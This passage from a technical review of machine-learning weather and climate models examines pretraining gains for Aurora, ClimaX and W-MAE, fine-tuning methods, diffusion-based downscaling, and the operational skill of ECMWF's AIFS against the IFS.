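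The second Aurora test used ordinary weather variables on a 0.1° grid, for which ECMWF analyses go back only to 2016. Pretraining improved the forecasts by 25% on average compared with a network trained from scratch, even though the team put considerable effort into optimising that network.

Nguyen and colleagues compared ClimaX with an identical model trained from scratch on two forecasting tasks. In one, the models forecast North American weather three, five and seven days ahead from North American data alone, and ClimaX had the lowest errors throughout. A version pretrained on maps four times coarser came second for 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature, so pretraining helped even when its data were on a different grid.

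The other task was to forecast two-week averages for weeks 3–4 and 5–6. Pretraining lowered the error by 1% to 11%, and by about 4% on average. The largest gain was for 2 m temperature in weeks 5–6, where the error fell from 1.90 to 1.70 °C. But a U-Net, a standard convolutional network, had an error of 1.79 °C when trained from scratch, and in weeks 3–4 its error was nearly the same as ClimaX's (1.67 against 1.66 °C). The comparison also leaves out climatology, a strong baseline at this range. Beucler and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models built for weather forecasting often did worse than climatology after about ten days.

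Man and colleagues used masked pretraining on FourCastNet, then fine-tuned it to forecast rainfall. The pretrained network outperformed one without pretraining by nearly 30% when both trained on two years of data, and by nearly 20% with 37 years. The pretraining used only ERA5, so the gain cannot come from new kinds of data. It could come from learning to fill in hidden patches or from more training, because the pretrained network made 250 more passes through the data.

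In *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Aurora to forecast six-hour rainfall totals over China, a variable absent from its pretraining. Compared with the same network trained from scratch, the pretrained one had an RMSE 26% lower at 12 hours, 10% at 24 hours and 7% at 36 hours.

At 12 hours, however, the best network trained from scratch was a U-Net with 20 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Aurora's size. Pretrained Aurora's gain over that U-Net is 21%, compared with 26% over Aurora trained from scratch. A network with more than a billion parameters is a poor choice for a small dataset unless it is pretrained. Comparing Aurora with and without pretraining therefore measures how much pretraining helps Aurora, but can overstate how much it helps a forecaster who could choose a smaller network.

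These results also cast doubt on the rainfall scores of W-MAE, the main model of Man and colleagues. They report an ACC of 0.886 for its forecasts five days ahead, against 0.234 for FourCastNet. The fully fine-tuned Aurora reached only 0.481 over China at 36 hours. The two evaluations may differ in region and in how they treat rainfall, but such a high score at five days needs independent confirmation.

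### Why scarce data should gain most

Tomorrow's pollution depends on how pollutants enter the air, travel on the wind, react and settle. A network pretrained on weather has already learned much about the wind, so fine-tuning can focus on the rest. Ocean waves are similar because the wind raises them.

A linear model shows why the amount of data matters. Fitting p coefficients to n independent examples with noise variance σ² adds an expected error of about σ²p/n. Suppose pretraining leaves only k coefficients to fit, but also leaves a fixed error b because the pretrained part does not suit the new task perfectly. The two errors are then

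from scratch: σ²p/n  pretrained: σ²k/n + b

Take σ² = 1, p = 1,000, k = 100 and b = 0.05. With 5,000 examples, training from scratch gives an error of 0.20, and pretraining reduces it to 0.07. With 50,000 examples, pretraining increases the error from 0.02 to 0.052. Weather networks are not linear, and full fine-tuning can shrink b by also changing the pretrained part, so the example most closely describes a network whose pretrained part stays frozen.

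The measured gains mostly follow this pattern:

| Task | Network | Data for the task | Gain from pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air pollution, up to 5 days | Aurora | 3,410 analyses, plus 55,520 states of a coarser reanalysis | 54% |
| Weather at 0.1° | Aurora | 10,230 analyses | 25% |
| Rainfall, two years of data | FourCastNet with masked pretraining | About 2,900 states | Nearly 30% |
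| Rainfall, 37 years of data | FourCastNet with masked pretraining | About 54,000 states | Nearly 20% |

The two rainfall rows are the cleaner test because they share the same network and task, whereas the two Aurora tasks differ in more than the amount of data. The count also overstates how much comparable CAMS data there is. Upgrades in July 2019 and May 2021 changed the particle values or the model's vertical levels, so the older analyses describe a somewhat different system.

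ClimateBench, a benchmark for predicting yearly climate from emissions, has only 754 data points. Nguyen and colleagues found that ClimaX did slightly better on it with frozen attention layers than with full fine-tuning, and they attribute the difference to overfitting. For the daily temperature range, the benchmark's combined error was 10.7 with frozen layers, 12.0 with full fine-tuning and 15.8 when the model was trained from scratch. For surface temperature, the three versions were within 3% of each other.

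By the same reasoning, wave forecasts should gain a great deal from pretraining, because ECMWF's wave analyses supplied only 8,770 states from 2016 to 2021. An IFS upgrade in June 2018 also changed the character of these analyses, so Bodnar and colleagues finished the fine-tuning on data from July 2018 onwards. They report no wave network trained from scratch, so the gain has not been measured.

### Results that lack the control

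Aurora, a pretrained weather model, learned to forecast ocean waves from six years of data. In forecasts for 2022, it matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based wave forecast on 86% of the wave targets, and on 91% at a lead time of three days. The same model was not trained from scratch for comparison, so these results don't measure how much pretraining helped.

Aurora's pollution forecasts were as good as or better than CAMS's on 74% of targets from June to November 2022. CAMS did better on most gases and particles at 12 hours and on ozone in the upper atmosphere. The forecasts were scored against CAMS's own analysis, which may have favoured CAMS at short lead times because few measurements correct its pollution values near the ground. For unhealthy levels of fine particles, Aurora had 4% higher precision than CAMS but 8% lower recall, so it gave fewer false alarms but missed more episodes. Users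 who issue health warnings may prefer the opposite balance.

ClimaX's global forecasts also lack a comparison with the same model trained from scratch. At 5.625° resolution, a ResNet (a convolutional network) beat ClimaX at six hours on all four variables tested. Its RMSE for 500 hPa geopotential was 47 m²/s², against 63 for ClimaX. ClimaX was ahead from three days onwards, with 244 m²/s² against the ResNet's 305 at three days. At 14 days ClimaX also beat the IFS, with 790 against 1,012 m²/s², but smoothing alone can lower a model's RMSE at that range.

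W-MAE's forecasts of wind, temperature and height remained stable over long rollouts, while a FourCastNet trained on two years of data became useless after 24 hours. The two networks differed in architecture as well as pretraining. A version of W-MAE trained on 37 years of data used FourCastNet's Fourier layers, but it was less accurate than the two-year version beyond about 130 hours. Man and colleagues suggest that its training was incomplete because it had 200 passes of pretraining instead of 600.

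Aurora matched or beat GraphCast on 94% of targets at 0.25° after both were fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. Bodnar and colleagues credit Aurora's varied pretraining data, its size and its fine-tuning method. Their comparison cannot separate these causes, because Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast. At long lead times, Aurora's forecasts also resemble an ensemble mean more closely, which by itself lowers their RMSE.

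### More datasets and larger networks

Bodnar and colleagues pretrained the full-size Aurora on five mixes of data to find out which data help. They gave each run 150,000 updates and scored its six-hour forecasts without fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Result on ERA5 for 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| ERA5 alone | Baseline |
| ERA5 and two climate simulations | Better for almost everything except 2 m temperature |
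| The same, plus IFS ensemble and HRES forecasts | Better still at the surface and at the levels that the ensemble data cover |
| ERA5, the simulations, forecasts for at most one day ahead, and US analyses, chosen to cover the whole atmosphere | Best overall, and the mix behind Aurora's main results |
| All ten datasets | Often worse than ERA5 alone |

Pretraining on the climate simulations improved forecasts of ERA5, although the simulations are less accurate than ERA5. Bodnar and colleagues think the simulations expose the network to weather patterns that the historical record lacks.

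The team offers two explanations for the failure of the largest mix. Some of the added data fit the target badly, because MERRA-2 has a coarser grid and a set of older US ensemble forecasts covers only three levels near the ground. The training may also have been too short. In 150,000 updates, the network processed about 4.8 million states, less than half of the almost 11 million in the ten datasets. The test therefore does not show that the extra data are harmful in themselves. Even the best mix made humidity forecasts worse at some levels when the team scored them against HRES-fc0.

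The varied data helped most with extremes. For surface variables in 2022, errors on unusually high or low values fell by up to 35% compared with pretraining on ERA5 alone. The score counts only grid points where the true value was more than a set number of standard deviations from the local average, so a model that predicted extremes too often would also do well on it. The true values came from HRES, and several of the added datasets were products of the IFS, so some of the improvement may reflect a closer fit to the IFS rather than better prediction of rare weather. The results are also for six-hour forecasts, so they don't measure how well the model forecasts an extreme several days ahead.

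Larger networks helped steadily but slowly. Bodnar and colleagues trained versions with 113 million, 290 million, 660 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared them after the same computing time, 5,000 GPU hours. The validation loss followed

L ∝ N^(−0.026)

where N is the number of parameters. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.026) ≈ 0.94, a gain of about 6%. If the rule held indefinitely, cutting the loss by 20% would take a network more than 5,000 times as large.

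The benefit of more pretraining data also depends on model size. Nguyen and colleagues pretrained four sizes of ClimaX on data from one to five climate models and scored their three-day forecasts. The two larger networks improved with every added dataset, while the two smaller ones gained little and sometimes got worse.

### The cost of adapting a model

The most accurate way to fine-tune ClimaX also took the most compute. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each variable and lead time, and each copy took about 15 hours on eight V100 GPUs. Covering four variables at seven lead times takes 28 copies, or 420 hours. One copy per lead time that predicts all variables together takes 105 hours and was nearly as accurate, except for 2 m temperature. One copy per variable that covers all lead times takes 60 hours, but it failed at two weeks and one month because it was fine-tuned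 only on lead times up to seven days. A single copy that steps forward six hours at a time takes 15 hours, but its errors grew quickly after the first day.

Adapting Aurora took a small team four to eight weeks per task. Fine-tuning for waves processed about 5% as many training examples as pretraining did. Fine-tuning for air pollution processed about 30% as many, because the team trained at length on the reanalysis before moving to the analyses.

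Small added modules can reduce this cost. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a pretrained matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices A and B:

output = Wx + BAx

A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about a million entries. If A and B have rank 8, they have 16,384 entries in total, or 1.6% as many, and training changes only those.

Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned all of Aurora's parameters on one or two forecast steps and used LoRA only for longer rollouts, to save memory. At each LoRA update, the training program draws a state from a store, forecasts one step ahead, adjusts the LoRA matrices, and puts the forecast back in the store. Over many updates, some stored states become forecasts for many days ahead, although the program never runs a whole rollout at once.

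Rollout training again lowered the RMSE but made the forecasts smoother. In forecasts of storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023, the versions with LoRA were closer to the analysis in central pressure, while those without it were closer in the strongest winds. A user could therefore switch the added LoRA matrices on or off depending on the forecast's purpose.

Cao and colleagues compared small modules with full fine-tuning and proposed their own method, WeatherPEFT. It has two parts. The first computes a few extra tokens from the layer that reads the input variables and feeds them into every block, so that the network has information about the task. The second chooses which pretrained parameters to update. It estimates each parameter's importance as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer:

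F = (1/N) Σ (∇ log P(Y_j | X_j))²

Each step updates only the parameters with the highest scores. To keep early noise from fixing the choice of parameters, the method adds a random number to each score and shrinks that number to zero during training. Because the choice can change from step to step, training may alter more parameters in total than it does in any one step.

The table gives SEEPS scores for rainfall over China. SEEPS is an error score that sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy according to the local climate. Lower scores are better.

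| Version of Aurora | Parameters trained in the main network | 12 h | 24 h | 36 h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 1,240 million | 0.470 | 0.578 | 0.660 |
| Pretrained, main network frozen | 0 | 0.581 | 0.720 | 0.790 |
| LoRA, small | 3.6 million | 0.495 | 0.634 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, larger | 57.8 million | 0.449 | 0.590 | 0.681 |
| WeatherPEFT, small | 3.4 million | 0.368 | 0.515 | 0.615 |
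| WeatherPEFT, larger | 52.4 million | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.526 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,247 million | 0.304 | 0.452 | 0.542 |

Fine-tuning with small LoRA modules did worse than training from scratch at all three lead times, so pretraining does not always help when too little of the network can change. The larger WeatherPEFT slightly beat full fine-tuning while updating about 4% of the parameters. Cao and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and independent tests would show whether the advantage holds when others tune those methods.

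### Where pretraining helped little, and what it can carry over

Cao and colleagues also used Aurora to correct the errors of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts. Full fine-tuning improved the CRPS for temperature and wind by only 1 to 2% over training from scratch. For 500 hPa geopotential, a ClimaX model trained from scratch did better than the pretrained Aurora (72.9 against 73.8 m²/s²). Cao and colleagues suggest that predicting the next state of the atmosphere is too different from correcting a forecast distribution for the pretraining to transfer well.

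Short-range gains also need checking over long rollouts. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on simulated fluid flows and chemical reactions, not weather. Over a short rollout, at least one fine-tuned model beat both networks trained from scratch in 26 of 30 combinations of dataset and training-set size. The networks trained from scratch were different from the pretrained ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Errors were larger over the full rollout than over the short one in 140 of 144 cases, typically by a factor of about two. Models did better than predicting the field's average everywhere in 104 cases over the short rollout and 53 over the full one.

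Errors grow in any rollout, including those of the models trained from scratch. The best model at short range usually remained the best over the full rollout, so the study doesn't show that the advantage of pretraining disappears. But it found that a model can keep its lead while its forecasts become useless, which a score for the first few steps would miss.

Broad pretraining has not yet proved necessary for global medium-range forecasts. The leading ensemble models that Beucler and colleagues discuss in their review, including GenCast, FGN and AIFS-CRPS, do not use it. Even at three to four weeks, FuXi-S2S, which trained on daily ERA5 data, scored highest among largely learned systems in ECMWF's live forecasting contest at the time of the review. If the linear model above is a guide, pretraining adds less here because ERA5 already provides decades of data for exactly this task.

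The controlled tests also do not show which pretraining task is best. W-MAE's tests compare masked pretraining with no pretraining, and Aurora's compare next-step pretraining with no pretraining, so the larger percentages reported for Aurora do not mean next-step pretraining is better.

Pretraining can also pass on errors. Bodnar and colleagues found that Aurora's 2 m temperature forecasts behaved differently at the cold and warm extremes. They link this to the IFS's known weakness in winter cold, which learned models can pick up from IFS data. Beucler and colleagues warn that broad pretraining may spread biases from one task to another and does not guarantee good forecasts of extremes or of conditions outside the training data.

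## Downscaling with pretrained models

Downscaling estimates fine-resolution fields from coarse ones. Global climate models usually run on grids of about 100 km, which is too coarse for a flood model of a single river. Regional climate models, the established physics-based solution, cover one part of the world on a fine grid and take the weather at its edges from a global model. They need so much computing that some of the regions most vulnerable to climate change have few such simulations, according to *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a review from the international programme that coordinates this work. A trained network needs far less computing to run, and one that already represents large-scale weather might need less regional data to learn downscaling.

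### Many fine maps fit one coarse map

Downscaling from a 1° grid to a 0.1° grid splits each coarse cell into 100 fine ones. The coarse value fixes their average but not how the total is divided among them. Terrain and the surrounding weather help predict that division, since moist wind from the west drops more rain on western slopes. They are much less useful for predicting where a thunderstorm will form.

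Suppose a coarse cell contains 16 fine cells and has an average rainfall of 5 mm, all from one storm that dropped 80 mm on a single fine cell. One fine cell contains a ridge, which gives it a 25% chance of being the cell hit, and the other 15 have a 5% chance each. A network trained on squared error predicts the average outcome, which is 20 mm on the ridge and 4 mm everywhere else. The total is right, but the peak is a quarter of the real one and no cell stays dry. A network trained on absolute error would predict no rain anywhere, because every cell is more likely to be dry than wet.

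A generative downscaler, such as a diffusion model, instead draws one of the 16 possible maps, and repeated draws form an ensemble. In *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026) set up a shared test for downscaling daily temperature and rainfall to about 10 km in the Alps, South Africa and New Zealand. Of the 40 models entered, the generative ones had clear advantages over those that produce a single map.

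### Training data with and without matching days

The simplest way to train a downscaler is with pairs of coarse and fine maps of the same day. Researchers can pair a coarse reanalysis with station measurements, or coarsen a fine dataset and train the network to restore the original detail. They can also pair a global climate model with a regional model nested inside it, since the global model drives the regional one. These pairs can include simulated future climates.

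A free-running climate model's simulated days don't correspond to particular days in the observed record. A network trained to turn the model's output into observations can learn the effects of season and place and the model's average errors, but not how a given day's coarse weather determines its local detail. Bias adjustment avoids this problem by correcting the distribution of simulated values. If a model's July days are 2 °C too warm on average, bias adjustment cools them all, and if the wettest 1% of days are too dry, it makes them wetter. Downscaling a climate projection usually requires both adding detail and correcting bias.

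### Fine-tuning the whole network

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned ClimaX to convert 5.625° fields from MPI-ESM, a CMIP6 climate model, into ERA5 fields at 1.40625°, with 16 fine grid cells for each coarse one. They compared it with a ResNet, a U-Net, and the same network trained from scratch.

Pretraining made little difference. The RMSE for temperature at 850 hPa was 3.49 °C with pretraining, 3.58 °C from scratch and 3.60 °C for the ResNet. For 2 m temperature, the pretrained and scratch versions had RMSEs of 2.79 and 2.80 °C, and their wind scores were within 1% of each other. The average bias in 500 hPa geopotential improved more clearly, from −54 to 3 m²/s².

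Most of the remaining error probably comes from the mismatch between the input and target days. ClimaX's RMSE for 500 hPa geopotential was 807 m²/s², slightly higher than the 790 of its 14-day forecasts. Two unrelated days typically differ by about this much, and no downscaler can remove that difference. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well ClimaX adds local detail, and it did not include rainfall.

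Prithvi WxC, the IBM and NASA model pretrained on MERRA-2, also has a version fine-tuned for downscaling. In *Prithvi WxC*, Schmude and colleagues (2024) tested the model on downscaling, among other tasks, and IBM (2024) says the released version can increase the resolution of weather and climate data by up to 12 times. A later study from IBM Research and its partners gives more direct evidence of what the model's features add.

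### Frozen features for a rainfall generator

*Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (Ribeiro, Guevara and colleagues, 2026) estimates daily rainfall over the Colorado River Basin at 0.1° from ERA5 weather data coarsened to 1°. The coarse input included wind, temperature, humidity and similar variables, but no rainfall. The researchers trained on data from 1985 to 2009 and tested on data from 2013 to 2015, generating five rainfall maps for each day.

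All three versions used the same diffusion network but fed it the coarse weather data in different ways. The simplest upsampled the coarse maps to the fine grid and stacked them with the noisy rainfall map. The other two encoded the weather data as a set of features, which the diffusion network used through cross-attention at each denoising step. One of these had a small convolutional encoder trained from scratch, and the other had the frozen encoder from Prithvi WxC.

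| How the diffusion model receives the weather | CRPS (mm/day) | Mean error of yearly maximum (mm/day) | Values of 100–200 mm/day, relative to the true number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacked coarse maps | 0.511 | 9.5 | Almost none |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 0.581 | 8.3 | About 17% |
| Frozen Prithvi WxC encoder | 0.557 | 8.9 | Over 50% |

The stacked version had the best CRPS but lost nearly all the extreme rain. Only 263 of about 24 million daily values in the test exceeded 100 mm, so they barely affect an average score. Prithvi WxC's advantage at high intensities is also uncertain, because one storm can cover neighbouring cells and the 263 values may come from only a few storms. The last column shows how often heavy rain occurs in the generated maps, whether or not it falls in the right place. The encoder trained from scratch had the smaller mean error on the yearly maximum.

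Pretraining seemed to help more when data were scarce. With 5 years of training data instead of 25, the CRPS worsened by 16% with Prithvi WxC and by 20% with the encoder trained from scratch. The Prithvi WxC version needed 10 years of data to beat the stacked version on error in the power spectrum of the rainfall maps, and the scratch version needed 20. But with all 25 years, the reported spectral error for Prithvi WxC was 5.23 in this test and 5.54 in the main comparison, where the scratch encoder's was 5.39. Differences between the two encoders may therefore be no larger than the variation between training runs.

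The two encoders differ in more than pretraining. The Prithvi WxC version has 85 million trainable parameters and 216 million frozen ones, while the other has 53 million trainable parameters. A Prithvi WxC encoder with random parameters would have been a cleaner control. The target data also add uncertainty, because the 0.1° rainfall comes from ERA5-Land, which does not directly use rainfall measurements.

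### Adapting a global model to one region

In *From Global to Local*, Kamzela, Kubiak and colleagues (2026) combined downscaling with forecasting. They kept Aurora frozen and trained small networks, called heads, to produce six-hour forecasts for the contiguous United States at 0.025° from ERA5 input at 0.25°. Aurora represents each 1° × 1° patch with 1,024 numbers, which its own last layer converts into 4 × 4 grid values. The new heads convert the same 1,024 numbers into 40 × 40 values. The training targets came from fine-scale datasets made with WRF, a physics-based regional weather model. Training took less than 10 hours on one H100 GPU.

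The table gives the RMSE for 2022 against HRRR, an analysis of US weather at about 3 km.

| Method | 2 m temperature (°C) | 10 m west–east wind (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpolated ERA5 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| Head that uses Aurora's 4 × 4 output | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Head of the same depth that uses the 1,024 numbers | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Best head, with a detailed terrain map | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| WRF forecast | 1.17 | 1.38 |

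Using the 1,024 numbers from Aurora's internal representation instead of its finished 0.25° forecast lowered the temperature error by 13%, so the representation contains local information that the forecast lacks. But Kamzela and colleagues did not train heads on a version of Aurora without pretraining, so how much pretraining contributed is unknown.

Measurements from about 1,800 weather stations provide a check that does not depend on WRF. At these stations, the best head had a temperature error of 1.70 °C, compared with 1.88 °C for the WRF forecast and 1.72 °C for simple interpolation of ERA5. Interpolated ERA5 may have come so close because ERA5 itself uses station temperatures. For wind, the best head's error was clearly lower, at 1.52 m/s against 1.81 for interpolated ERA5 and 1.77 for WRF.

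Interpolated ERA5 surface pressure had an error of 13.4 hPa against HRRR, which corresponds to a height difference of roughly 110 m, since pressure depends mainly on elevation. A head without a detailed terrain map reduced the error to about 0.4 hPa, so it must have learned the fine terrain of the United States from its training targets. This knowledge would be useless in another country. Kamzela and colleagues found that one head can train on several regions at once, but they leave tests outside the training area to future work and do not cover rainfall.

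### A generative model as a prior

A diffusion model trained only on fine weather maps can downscale without ever seeing a coarse and fine pair. It serves as a prior, a model of which fine maps are plausible, and the coarse map constrains it as it generates. Let x be the noisy fine map at some stage of denoising and y the given coarse map. The direction in which to adjust x has two parts:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

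The first part, which comes from the pretrained model, moves the map towards plausible weather, and the second moves it towards agreement with the coarse map. To compute the second part, the program estimates the finished fine map, averages it to the coarse grid and measures the difference from y. If a coarse cell should average 5 mm of rain and the estimate averages 3 mm, the second part adds rain there, and the first part determines where in the cell the rain can plausibly fall. Only the averaging rule changes between tasks, so the same model can handle different resolutions without retraining.

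In *WIND*, Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026) pretrained such a model on sequences of five ERA5 states at 1.5°, then used it to downscale ERA5 from 6° to 1.5° for all of 2021. They compared it with a UViT, which has the same basic architecture, and a Fourier network, both trained from scratch on paired data for this task.

| RMSE | WIND, no downscaling training | UViT, trained for the task | Fourier network, trained for the task |
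| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m temperature (°C) | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10 m west–east wind (m/s) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Geopotential, average over levels (m²/s²) | 45.2 | 25.9 | 52.4 |
| Six-hour precipitation (mm) | 1.77 | 1.43 | 1.55 |

The specialised UViT had a lower RMSE than WIND. However, WIND draws random samples while the UViT predicts an average, and even a perfect random draw would have an RMSE 41% higher than the perfect average. This difference could explain the gap for most variables, where WIND's RMSE was 22% to 40% higher, but it could not fully explain the 75% gap for geopotential. WIND's humidity and rainfall maps kept a more realistic amount of fine detail than the UViT's. WIND's advantages are therefore realism and flexibility, but it generates maps more slowly. In a related test, the constraint made sampling about 6 to 10 times slower.

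In *Longwang*, Wang and Visioni (2026) attempted a much harder reconstruction, from monthly rainfall totals at 2° to daily rainfall at 0.25°. Each coarse value must become 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 fine ones. They trained the prior on ERA5 rainfall alone, with the calendar month and location as extra inputs. They tested it on 28 blocks of ERA5 data from 2020 to 2024, each 32 days long and 32° wide.

The quality of the prior matters a lot because the coarse input contains so little information. The heaviest rain contributed 26% of the total in ERA5, 21% with Longwang, 39% with an otherwise identical prior that lacked month and location, and none with interpolation spread evenly over the days. The prior without context met the monthly total by concentrating the rain in too few, too intense events. Wang and Visioni did not compare Longwang with a downscaler trained on paired data, so their test shows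 that context improves the prior but not whether using a prior works better than ordinary training. The prior also inherits the weaknesses of ERA5's rainfall.

Longwang can also downscale climate model output directly, because its training doesn't require coarse and fine data from the same days. Wang and Visioni applied it to July rainfall over East China from six CMIP6 models, using ERA5 only as a reference for patterns and intensities. A setting controls how closely the result must follow the coarse input. A strong constraint preserves each model's large-scale rainfall pattern, including its errors, while a weak one moves the result towards ERA5, which corrects errors but could also erase a real change in climate. Two of the models produced no daily rainfall above about 140 mm, and Longwang added these heavier amounts.

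### Heavy rain, new regions and warmer climates

For heavy rain, how a downscaler is trained and how it uses its input have so far mattered more than pretraining. Training with squared error removes the peaks even when the features are good, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that a diffusion model can also lose them if it receives the weather as stacked maps. Pretrained features may recover more of the extremes, but the evidence is 263 values from one river basin.

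Pretraining on global data could also help in regions with few measurements. Rampal and colleagues report that downscalers trained in one region lose much of their skill elsewhere, whereas a physics-based regional model can generally be set up for a new area. A global encoder has at least been trained on the large-scale weather of every region. However, none of the studies above trains a downscaler in one region and tests it in another, and the pressure results from the United States show that a head can learn a lot that is specific to its training region.

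Warmer climates are a harder case because pretraining on reanalysis covers only past weather. Aich and colleagues tested WIND on the storm that flooded parts of western Germany in July 2021, making the starting state 2 °C warmer and 14% more humid. When the model ran freely, average peak rainfall rose by only 7% because the model drifted back towards the climate of its training data. When they held the global mean temperature and humidity at the higher values throughout, it rose by 13.9%. That matches the roughly 14% expected from the extra moisture, but the experiment prescribed the moisture and covered one storm for 24 hours.

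Wang and Visioni found a related limit when they used Longwang to downscale MPI-ESM projections of West African rainfall for August 2041. Longwang preserved the large-scale differences between three scenarios, but the fine detail it added was broadly similar in all of them. This detail may be right, or the prior may be adding present-day storms to a future climate, and there are no observations to check it against.

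Training on simulations of future climates addresses the problem more directly. Rampal and colleagues cite a diffusion model trained on regional simulations for the UK that reproduced the main changes in daily rainfall, up to the heaviest 0.1% of values, though it got the size of the changes somewhat wrong. Other networks of this kind have underestimated the change in extremes. Foundation models could also be pretrained on simulations of future climates, but researchers have barely explored whether this improves their response to warming.

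## Forecast skill against operational numerical systems

Researchers have tested learned models most thoroughly on global forecasts up to two weeks ahead, usually against ECMWF's IFS. The learned models now have lower average errors than the IFS for most variables, by a margin that depends on the starting analysis, the data used as truth, and whether the forecasts were statistically corrected. For wind near the ground, the IFS is still more accurate in some comparisons.

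### Headline results since 2022

Papers that introduce a model often report the share of targets on which it beats a baseline. A target is one variable at one height and one lead time, such as temperature at 850 hPa three days ahead. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast and HRES on 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, which makes 1,380 targets.

| Model | Physics-based baseline | Score | Result |
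| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FourCastNet (2022) | IFS single forecast | RMSE and ACC | About equal at short lead times for large-scale variables, better for rain |
| Pangu-Weather (2022) | IFS single forecast | RMSE and ACC | Better on all variables tested, up to 7 days |
| GraphCast (2022) | HRES | RMSE | Better on 90% of 1,380 targets, up to 10 days |
| GenCast (2023) | IFS ENS | CRPS | Better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, up to 15 days |
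| Aurora at 0.1° (2024) | HRES | RMSE | Better on 92% of targets |

FourCastNet matched the IFS at shorter lead times but not in the medium range. For five-day forecasts of Z500, Bi and colleagues found an RMSE of 463 m²/s² for FourCastNet, 334 for the IFS and 297 for Pangu-Weather. HRES was more accurate than GraphCast mostly in the stratosphere. Outside the 50 and 100 hPa levels, GraphCast was more accurate on 99.7% of 1,180 targets.

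The share of targets on which a model does better does not measure the size of its lead. It also overstates the evidence, because a model that forecasts temperature better at 500 hPa on day five will almost certainly also do so at 600 hPa and half a day later.

The baselines also differ in difficulty. HRES is at a disadvantage on RMSE at long lead times, where smoothing favours the learned models. GenCast's result is less affected by this problem because GenCast and IFS ENS both forecast a distribution, and the CRPS rewards the same qualities in both. Aurora's comparison with HRES has a different strength, as both started from the same analysis and ran at the same resolution.

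### AIFS in operation

ECMWF ran its own learned model, AIFS, four times a day in a test phase from October 2023. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes AIFS Single, the version that became operational on 25 February 2025. It produces one forecast and was trained with a squared-error loss. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025. Both run alongside the IFS, start from its analysis and forecast 15 days ahead.

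AIFS Single first trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2022, then on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, with rollouts that grew to three days. Its test version often forecast negative rainfall and too much light rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed most of this by changing the last layer of the network. The layer replaces negative rainfall with zero, so the network can forecast dry weather by outputting any negative number instead of exactly zero. For convective rain, which falls from showers and thunderstorms, the network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 and the layer multiplies it by the total, so convective rain can no longer exceed total rain, as it often did before.

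In ECMWF's evaluation for 2025, medium-range errors were typically 5 to 15% lower for AIFS than for the IFS, for most variables near the surface and aloft. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, add that rainfall forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to gaining half a day to a full day of lead time. For comparison, IFS Cycle 49r1 of November 2024 improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011.

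Outside the tropics, AIFS ENS typically has 10 to 20% fewer large errors than IFS ENS in winter forecasts of 2 m temperature five days ahead, according to Haiden (2026). Much of this reduction comes from calm, stable weather. AIFS Single is also less jumpy than the IFS, meaning that its successive forecasts for the same moment differ less. For temperature at 850 hPa in the winter of 2025–26, the differences were about 20% smaller.

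The first AIFS ENS beat IFS ENS by up to 25% on the scorecard that Lang and Magnusson published, but it was worse for temperature at 100 hPa and for 10 m wind at weather stations. It also produced traces of rain or snow in deserts, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours. After day seven, its forecasts sometimes showed unrealistic cold spells over high ground and the Red Sea.

ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted in October 2025 that AIFS performed much like several other learned models and that their skill had fallen slightly over the previous 12 months. Haiden and Chevallier give no cause in their summary. The weather may have been harder to predict that year, and Cycle 49r1 had also changed the analysis AIFS starts from.

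### Why AIFS has lower large-scale errors

Smoothing explains little of the AIFS lead in the large-scale flow. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, measured how much six-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height vary from one date to another. AIFS Single varied by 120 m, nearly as much as HRES at 121 m, while the analyses varied by 124 m and the ensemble mean by only 110 m.

Magnusson's explanation, which he presents as work in progress, is that errors grow more slowly in AIFS than in the IFS. When moist air rises and rain forms, the condensing water heats the air around it and can disturb the jet stream. If the IFS puts the rain in the wrong place, it misplaces the heating too, and the error can spread from one rain band to the large-scale flow within days. AIFS Single forecasts smoother rain, so its heating is probably smoother and less often badly misplaced. The cases in which AIFS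 errors grew much more slowly tended to involve rain. But AIFS may also have smaller systematic errors in such weather, and his comparison does not separate the two causes.

### The upgrade of 12 May 2026

AIFS takes its starting state from the IFS, so a change in the IFS can make its forecasts worse. AIFS ENS forecasts got worse when ECMWF started them from experimental analyses of the new IFS Cycle 50r1. ECMWF therefore upgraded both systems on the same day and fine-tuned AIFS v2 partly on Cycle 50r1 analyses.

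ECMWF also trains the new AIFS ENS with a different loss, which scores forecasts at several spatial scales. It dropped the step that coarsened the previous state before adding the predicted change. Both AIFS versions gained a level at 10 hPa and forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover.

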